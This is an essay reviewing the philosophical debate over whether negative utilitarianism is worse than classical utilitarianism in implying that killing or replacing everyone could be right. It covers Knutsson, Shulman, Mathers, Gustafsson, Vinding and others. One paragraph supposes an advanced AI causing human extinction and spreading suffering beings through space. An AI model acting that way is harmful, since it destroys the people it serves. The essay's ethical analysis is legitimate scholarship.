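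Knutsson says that a negative utilitarian need not defend the theory in his way. In a later essay, *My moral view*, he includes "no positive value" in his outlook but declines to adopt any overarching moral theory.

### Would killing everyone ever be the best act?

Another common reply is that real people will never be in a situation where killing everyone is the best available act. For Knutsson, such a situation requires only that at least one agent, at any point in time, could kill everyone and that doing so would be optimal according to the theory. He thinks killing everyone without replacement is roughly as likely to become optimal under negative utilitarianism as killing everyone and replacing them with beings with greater well-being is under classical utilitarianism, although he doesn't claim to settle the matter.

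One practical reason against killing applies to both theories. People with unusual moral goals usually achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them, so even a single-minded utilitarian has strong reasons to take other people's wishes into account.

Other considerations depend on what would happen after we were gone. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals and nobody to help them. This matters most if Knutsson's gloomy view of wild animals' lives is correct. That view makes losing the world seem less bad, but it also makes killing only humans look like a poor way to reduce suffering. Even if all sentient life on Earth ended, beings that suffer could evolve again.

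Space settlement adds further uncertainty. If humanity survives, it might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe, or settle regions that another civilisation would have filled with more suffering. But human settlers might also multiply suffering far beyond Earth, and extinction would prevent that. Whether negative utilitarianism favours extinction depends on which of these is more likely, and Knutsson gives no estimates.

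Knutsson also considers an argument based on correlated choices, drawing on work by Caspar Oesterheld. It assumes a decision theory on which agents should consider what their choices indicate about the behaviour of similar agents elsewhere, as well as what their choices cause. It therefore has no force for someone who counts only the effects of an act. Suppose, with invented figures, that killing everyone would achieve 1,000 units of good by an agent's own standards. Choosing to do so also raises by 0.001 the probability the agent assigns to each of ten million similar agents doing something 1,000 units bad by those standards. The expected loss is ten million units, against a gain of 1,000. A very large universe may well contain enough such agents. Knutsson thinks the argument helps both theories equally.

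Knutsson also doubts the common view that killing everyone without replacement would be more feasible than killing and replacing everyone. One reason is that an advanced AI that caused human extinction might spread through space and create vastly more sentient beings. Those beings might suffer on an enormous scale, which gives a negative utilitarian a strong reason not to use AI to end human life. A classical utilitarian might hope they would be happy, but a failure could destroy the chance of a huge amount of well-being or create suffering instead. Knutsson thinks a careful, peaceful approach to AI would plausibly be best by the classical standard. He allows that an agent might one day be confident enough in an AI's values for killing everyone to be optimal on either theory, and says that comparing the probabilities would take a more detailed analysis.

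His estimate of rough equality is therefore quite tentative. The opposing claim that negative utilitarianism is more dangerous in practice is also quite tentative, and he is right that those who make it need to argue for it. The practical reply also doesn't address the original cases, which stipulate that killing everyone would have the best results. It can help only if we should judge moral theories by situations that might really arise.

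### Good dispositions

Indirect utilitarians agree with other utilitarians about what makes an act right, but think that people usually do best by following moral rules and developing good character instead of calculating. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism this way against objections about killing on a smaller scale. Someone with the best dispositions would refuse to kill everyone, just as a decent doctor would refuse to kill a patient to take her organs.

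Knutsson mainly answers that this doesn't change the criterion of rightness. If killing everyone would have the best results, the theory still says it is right, and a person who refuses acts wrongly, though out of good character. He adds that the best dispositions vary from person to person. If killing everyone would be right, it would probably be best for at least someone, such as a president or dictator, to be prepared to do it in special circumstances. And if indirect utilitarians think we should sometimes calculate, a choice with stakes this high is a strong candidate for calculation.

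The point about dictators is less secure than the others, because other people might notice such a readiness to kill and stop cooperating. Knutsson mentions that classical utilitarians could argue this way, but negative utilitarians could too, so the appeal to good dispositions gives neither theory an advantage.

Knutsson concludes that none of the replies defends classical utilitarianism more convincingly than it defends negative utilitarianism. Johan Gustafsson, who rejects negative utilitarianism, accepts a similar point about objections that have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* quotes him as writing that such objections "have little force" in comparing the two theories.

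### Shulman and the all-powerful dictator

The researcher Carl Shulman challenged the replacement cases in Ngo's thread on 6 September 2019. He said he wasn't a utilitarian, though he had more sympathy for consequentialism than most people. He thought that acting on such ideas would probably defeat a utilitarian's own purposes, and that utilitarians should bind themselves not to harm everyone else because they would gain more from cooperation than from conflict. He also objected on grounds that didn't depend on results. He gave weight to contractarianism, on which morality consists of terms that people could agree to live by, and thought this greatly outweighed the utilitarian case for replacement. He added that it would be absurdly single-minded to refuse to leave existing beings even one galaxy when billions are available.

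Knutsson replied two days later with the case of a totalitarian leader so powerful that other people's wishes make no tactical difference. This leader has never promised to avoid violence and now has the chance to kill and replace everyone. Knutsson asked whether it would be optimal at that moment for the leader to commit to avoiding violence. He wrote that it isn't enough that most people could bind themselves in advance, since the theory applies to every agent in every situation.

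Shulman answered that even this dictator would have practical reasons for restraint. The dictator might be living in a computer simulation that someone had designed to study such choices, might one day meet aliens, or might learn from the choice how dictators on other planets would act. He accepted that a thought experiment could rule out these reasons, and that the dictator would then commit atrocities. He thought this gave everyone else a reason to keep such people and ideologies from power. Knutsson replied that the reasons for restraint were speculative and that new discoveries might overturn them, in which case killing everyone could become optimal.

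Magnus Vinding pointed out that a pure classical utilitarian can't use Shulman's appeal to contractarian values. Brian Tomasik suggested that even a pure utilitarian should think in contractarian ways in almost any practical situation. Shulman basically agreed, but said he would reject replacement even without the practical reasons. His position is therefore a reason to doubt both classical and negative utilitarianism, which is compatible with Knutsson's thesis.

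Only one of Shulman's remarks favours classical over negative utilitarianism. He thought that the case for keeping an ideology from power applied "even more strongly" to negative utilitarianism, because that view treats no part of anyone's life as good in itself, even if the person values it. Knutsson referred him to the paper and offered to discuss the comparison in a separate thread.

Shulman has identified a real difference, since a classical utilitarian counts the happiness that people would lose. But the difference matters little in Suboptimal Earth, where classical utilitarianism requires killing them anyway. It may also matter less in practice than Shulman thought, because negative utilitarians have few allies who share their goal and so have especially strong reasons to compromise while others can stop them. Neither theory offers much protection against a dictator whom nobody can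 stop.

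## Have later critics found a difference that favours classical utilitarianism?

Knutsson challenged critics to find a different argument, or to show that their own theory handles the elimination cases better. Someone who rejects both classical and negative utilitarianism can ignore the challenge.

Several people have since looked for a relevant difference, mostly on forums and in unpublished papers. No journal reply to Knutsson seems to have appeared by December 2026, though the original objection to negative utilitarianism still worries people who write for journals. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023), for example, bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. That may repair the theory, but it doesn't settle how the older version compares with classical utilitarianism.

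### Near-perfect worlds

In *Against Suffering-Minimization*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, nathanhb argued that negative utilitarianism, consistently applied, recommends eliminating every being that can suffer. A commenter, JoA, brought up Knutsson's paper in reply. On 9 January another, David Mathers, pointed out that the paper doesn't try to show that negative utilitarianism avoids this implication, only that it belongs to a larger and more popular group of theories that share it.

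Mathers thought the circumstances in which a theory recommends extinction also matter. Negative utilitarianism recommends it even in utopias where the risk of extreme suffering is very low and everyone knows the risk but wants to go on living. Suppose ten billion people have wonderful lives, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that one of them will someday be tortured. The expected suffering is tiny but above zero, so if expected results decide what is right, negative utilitarianism requires killing them all, while classical utilitarianism forbids it.

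A negative utilitarian could ignore very small chances, but Mathers suspected that this would cause problems elsewhere. Suppose the rule is to ignore any chance below one in a million. Someone could then take a million separate risks of causing torture, each just under that limit. They would have about a 63 percent chance of causing torture at least once, yet none of these risks would count against their actions.

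The inhabitants' wish to live makes the case more disturbing, but it doesn't distinguish the two theories, since classical utilitarianism requires killing everyone in Suboptimal Paradise even though they may want to live too. The outcomes differ more. After the classical utilitarian killing, there is at least as much happiness as before, whereas the negative utilitarian killing leaves an empty world. Readers who mainly object to the killing may find the two about equally bad, while those who mainly object to the loss will find the negative utilitarian one much worse.

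Mathers also noted that some versions of negative utilitarianism give happiness positive weight, though it can never outweigh extreme suffering. If the risk of extreme suffering is the same either way, these versions, like classical utilitarianism, favour killing people to replace them with happier ones. They also still have the problem with low-risk utopias, so their defenders can't answer Mathers by saying that each side has its own bad cases.

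JoA accepted the next day that the utopian objection was reasonable. JoA was instead criticising people who reject negative utilitarianism because it recommends extinction in our own world, when classical utilitarianism might do so too if most wild invertebrates have bad lives. JoA added that, on the classical view, a good enough long-term future could outweigh those lives. On 12 January Mathers agreed that instantly rejecting any theory that recommends world destruction fits poorly with believing in classical utilitarianism, but still thought negative utilitarianism could have the worse problem.

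nathanhb's proposed alternative also faces a replacement argument. On this view, we should aim to realise value, which depends on something like the depth and complexity of experience. A future AI with far greater capacities than ours would therefore matter more than we do. If we ought to maximise depth, it could be right to kill us to make room for deeper minds. nathanhb doesn't draw this conclusion and could avoid it by adding a rule against killing, but either kind of utilitarian could add the same rule.

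### Does everything except suffering count for nothing?

Rob Bensinger made a related objection on the forum LessWrong in 2019. The core of it came from a comment he had written in 2018 about a different paper, after the 2017 draft of Knutsson's paper but before the published version. Bensinger found caring only about suffering as unappealing as caring only about the taste of bananas. He also cares about things like friendship, joy, adventure and learning, and he didn't see why they should matter only as ways to avoid suffering.

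Bensinger worried that strong negative utilitarianism gives no weight to any reason for letting people live, apart from effects on suffering. He distinguished this from the worry that a careful weighing of costs and benefits could sometimes justify killing a great many people, as it could under many theories. This distinction bears directly on Knutsson's comparison.

Bensinger gave an example in which pushing a button would annihilate all life forever. If you don't push it, billions of people will have billions of years of rich and happy life without any suffering, but you will have a barely noticeable itch on your shoulder blade for a second or two. Strong negative utilitarianism requires you to push the button. Bensinger expected some negative utilitarians to say that they would refrain to cooperate with people who hold other views, or because they might be wrong about ethics, and he asked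 whether that was really the reason not to push it.

A negative utilitarian in the discussion answered that things like friendship, autonomy and good food usually help to prevent suffering, so the theory gives us good reason to protect them. Knutsson ends his paper with similar replies to a related objection, that negative utilitarians have no duty to make people happier even when it requires no sacrifice. He argues that in real life it always requires some sacrifice, because the agent could have used the time to prevent severe suffering. Happier people also tend to suffer less, and since many people care about happiness, promoting it can be an easy way to cooperate with them.

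None of this answers the itch example, because Bensinger stipulates what will happen. Knutsson says only that critics must use realistic examples if they want to avoid unrealistic counterexamples to their own theory. A critic who accepts unrealistic cases against both theories can still use this one. But being counted may not protect people much, as the replacement cases show.

Teo Ajantaival, who defends views on which nothing is good in itself and some things are bad, answers more directly. A world could be full of knowledge, achievements and close relationships even if its inhabitants never felt pleasure or pain. Any theory that counts only the quality of experiences gives this world a value of zero, and so implies that ending all these lives painlessly would be better than adding the slightest pain. So a classical utilitarian who thinks well-being consists of pleasure also gives no weight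 to much of what people care about. Negative utilitarians go one step further and give no weight to pleasure either.

It is quite a large step, though. Many people can accept that an achievement nobody enjoys has no value, but far fewer can accept that joy itself has none. A classical utilitarian can also avoid Ajantaival's example by counting knowledge and friendship as parts of well-being. A negative utilitarian could similarly count their absence as bad.

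Ajantaival also thinks that a bias towards leaving things as they are distorts our reaction to near-perfect worlds, and that we should correct for it by imagining that the world doesn't exist yet and asking whether we would create it, knowing that someone in it would suffer. Refusing to create a world seems much less terrible than destroying one. The two choices are equivalent for anyone who judges acts only by the experiences that follow, so a classical utilitarian can't object that killing is different in itself. The test removes the violence from the example, but a classical utilitarian would gladly create the world, so it doesn't settle whether the happiness is worth having.

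Finally, Ajantaival offers cases that are meant to be worse than anything negative utilitarianism implies. In one, the choice is between a peaceful world of contented people without pleasure, which could last forever, and a world of intense bliss that ends in hellish suffering for a vast number of beings. If the bliss has a value of 1,000,000 and the suffering a value of −900,000, classical utilitarianism implies that the second world is better. Readers who think this outcome is worse than a painless end for everyone have a reason to prefer negative utilitarianism, but that reason concerns torment and has little to do with which theory more readily justifies killing.

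### Accepting replacement

Some utilitarians accept that killing and replacing everyone could be right. In the thread Richard Ngo started in 2019, one commenter wrote, "I'd rather throw the intuitions out than the framework." Halstead thought it a mistake to test theories against particular cases and compared the practice to mathematicians rejecting proofs that feel wrong. Many people refuse to believe the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about probability, but nobody takes this as a reason to revise probability theory.

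Halstead preferred to start from the premises that only subjective experience matters and that personal identity doesn't matter. To support the second, Halstead imagined that someone vaporises you in your sleep and a perfect copy appears a millisecond later. It is hard to say why this would be bad. Halstead wrote that these premises, with some further plausible ones, lead to utilitarianism, and that you should then find replacement acceptable.

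A negative utilitarian can accept both of Halstead's premises. The premises imply that a painless death is bad only because of the experiences it prevents, and negative utilitarians assume the same when they say that killing everyone would prevent suffering. Classical and negative utilitarianism differ on one of the further premises, that good experiences have value.

People who accept replacement on these grounds therefore cannot use the wickedness of killing everyone as evidence against negative utilitarianism. Neither can utilitarians who distrust our intuitions against killing innocent people. Knutsson lists Tännsjö, Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek among them.

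Halstead also had a reason for trusting the basic belief that well-being is good. Evolution may explain why we hate incest or want to punish wrongdoers whether or not those attitudes are correct, but Halstead didn't think anyone could explain away the belief about well-being this way. If that is right, it counts against negative utilitarianism. The claim is controversial, because creatures that believed their pleasures were worth pursuing would presumably have left more offspring too. In any case, it is an argument about the value of happiness, so someone who relies on it doesn't need the world destruction argument.

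### Bliss versus Torture

The most developed attempt to separate the theories, Gustafsson's *Against negative utilitarianism* (2022), also doesn't involve killing. It offers a new counterexample that he thinks has no classical counterpart. The paper is a draft dated 6 June 2022 and doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal since. Magnus Vinding replied the next day in a post for the Center for Reducing Suffering. The post is also in the center's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023).

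In Gustafsson's Bliss versus Torture case, the same people live equally long in both outcomes. In outcome A, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In outcome B, one person has a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. The table assumes a population of ten billion and uses invented values: 1 for the pain of a pinprick, a billion for the suffering in a century of torture and a million for the happiness in a century of bliss.

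| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: bliss and a pinprick for everyone | 10 quadrillion | 10 billion | About 10 quadrillion |
| B: torture for one, neutral lives for the rest | 0 | 1 billion | −1 billion |

Negative utilitarianism requires B because ten billion pinpricks add up to more suffering than one century of torture. Letting happiness break ties, as some negative utilitarians might suggest, wouldn't help, since the two sums of suffering aren't equal. Gustafsson argues that A is better on almost any plausible standard, because it has less torture and more equality, its worst-off person fares better, and it is overwhelmingly in everyone's interest.

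Writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding replied that the example works mainly because choosing torture to prevent many tiny pains is repugnant, and that classical utilitarians are committed to this choice as well. If we take the bliss out of A, so that everyone has a neutral century and then a pinprick, classical utilitarianism also chooses B, so Vinding thinks it gets the original case right by accident.

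He then gave a counterexample to classical utilitarianism, Torture for Micro Pleasures. Micro pleasures and micro pains are very slight and equally intense. In the first outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by one micro pain. In the second, one person has a century of torture, while everyone else has fifty years of micro pains, fifty years of micro pleasures and then two more micro pleasures. For a classical utilitarian, the two fifty-year periods cancel out, so each of these other people is at +2 instead of −1. If the torture is as bad as a billion micro pains, classical utilitarianism favours the second outcome once there are more than about 333 million other people. Negative utilitarianism favours the first, which contains much less suffering.

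Gustafsson had already discussed a case like this in a footnote. If the pleasures are as intense as the pains, he wrote, they should outweigh them, and anyone who disagrees may be imagining pleasures that are too weak. If we imagine the case properly, he thought, the second outcome would be in most people's interest, or at least the first would not be overwhelmingly in their interest. Vinding objected that this assumes what classical utilitarians need to show. A negative utilitarian could just as well say that a real micro pain is one that no pleasure can outweigh. Vinding also complained that Gustafsson's footnote does not consider the person who is tortured.

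Vinding is right that equal intensity doesn't guarantee equal importance, but the end of the footnote points to a real difference between the cases. In Bliss versus Torture, nearly all of us would say that everyone is far better off in A. In Torture for Micro Pleasures, the victim is far worse off in the second outcome, and it isn't obvious whether the others gain or lose. Classical utilitarianism implies sacrificing one person for small benefits to many, which is bad, but negative utilitarianism seems to imply making everyone worse off.

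A negative utilitarian has to deny that the people other than the torture victim are worse off in B. Vinding points out that Epicureans and many Buddhists would consider a life without any pain better than a century of bliss with a pinprick at the end. By this standard, everyone except the victim is better off in B. Each theory is consistent with people's interests as that theory measures them, so the case depends on which measure is right.

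The evidence about people's preferences doesn't support the negative utilitarian measure. Vinding cites research in which people gave suffering more weight than equally intense happiness. He also cites Brian Tomasik's informal survey of 99 people, in which roughly 45 percent said they wouldn't accept one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years. Such answers suggest that intense suffering matters enormously to people, but not that happiness matters so little that turning down a century of bliss to avoid a pinprick would be reasonable.

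For anyone who believes in happiness, Gustafsson has found a difference that favours classical utilitarianism. His argument is also the kind Knutsson said critics would need, because it doesn't depend on killing.

### Putting torture in a class of its own

Vinding's main answer is to adopt a lexical view, on which no number of pinpricks can be as bad as torture. Gustafsson agrees that this view implies we should choose A, but replies with another case. In C, everyone has a century of bliss, but one person then has the briefest and mildest pain that counts as severe. In D, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. The lexical view implies that we should choose D, however many people there are.

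In his post for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding says that someone could accept this by drawing the line between mild discomfort and genuine pain. D would then be a century of mild discomfort, which sounds much less horrible. But a line that low brings back the first problem. If we replace the pinprick in Bliss versus Torture with one second of genuine pain, that second falls on the same side of the line as torture, so enough of these seconds will outweigh a century of torture unless the view includes a second, higher line.

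He also suggests that one case of extreme suffering could be worse than any number of mild pains, even without a sharp line between the two. But we can get from torture to mild pain in small steps, making the pain slightly milder each time and giving it to many more people. If every step makes things worse, a huge number of mild pains is worse than torture. A defender of this view has to say that at least one step doesn't clearly make things worse, without being able to say which. Knutsson has worked on this problem using many-valued logic, in which a statement can be something other than true or false.

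Lexical views also differ in how they handle the elimination cases. In the table, the first lexical view gives happiness no weight, while the second ranks outcomes with equal amounts of extreme suffering by their balance of happiness and milder suffering.

| Theory | Bliss versus Torture | Paradise with one pinprick | Paradise with a tiny chance of torture | Suboptimal Paradise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
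| Strong negative utilitarianism | Torture | Kill everyone | Kill everyone | Either option is right |
| Lexical, happiness counts for nothing | Bliss | Kill everyone | Kill everyone | Either option is right |
| Lexical, happiness counts for something | Bliss | Let them live | Kill everyone | Kill and replace everyone |
| Classical utilitarianism | Bliss | Let them live | Let them live | Kill and replace everyone |

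The second lexical view handles the pinprick case well but has the two problems Mathers described. Classical utilitarianism gives the more appealing answer in every column except the last, though four chosen cases can't show how the theories compare overall. It would do worst in an added column for Ajantaival's blissful world with a hellish ending.

### Doing without a theory

Knutsson has moved away from choosing between such theories. In *My moral view*, he recommends focusing on reducing severe suffering and behaving well, and doubts that we need an overarching theory. He has noticed people accepting a monstrous implication of their favourite theory because they think every theory has counterintuitive implications. He replies that if all the existing theories are that problematic, "we need not choose any of them". He also worries that some people come to see the monstrous act as desirable,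 and that others can't make up their minds about plainly wrong acts because the overall consequences are so hard to assess.

Knutsson has kept to this approach in later work. His journal article *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* discusses trade-offs between preventing extinction and preventing suffering on a vast scale, without assuming any particular moral theory. JoA (2025) shared it on the forum in March, in a post with the same title.

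Knutsson says that his view has no implausible implications. A commenter on the forum disagreed, because the view includes the claim that no experiences are positive, which few people believe. Another commenter replied that a claim can be plausible without seeming obvious at first, since slavery once seemed obviously acceptable to many people. That is fair, but classical utilitarians can give the same reply when someone calls replacement implausible.

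Without a criterion of rightness, Knutsson no longer has to say that killing everyone would be right if it minimised suffering. A classical utilitarian could avoid the same kind of problem by giving up the claim that we must always maximise happiness, while still believing that happiness is good.
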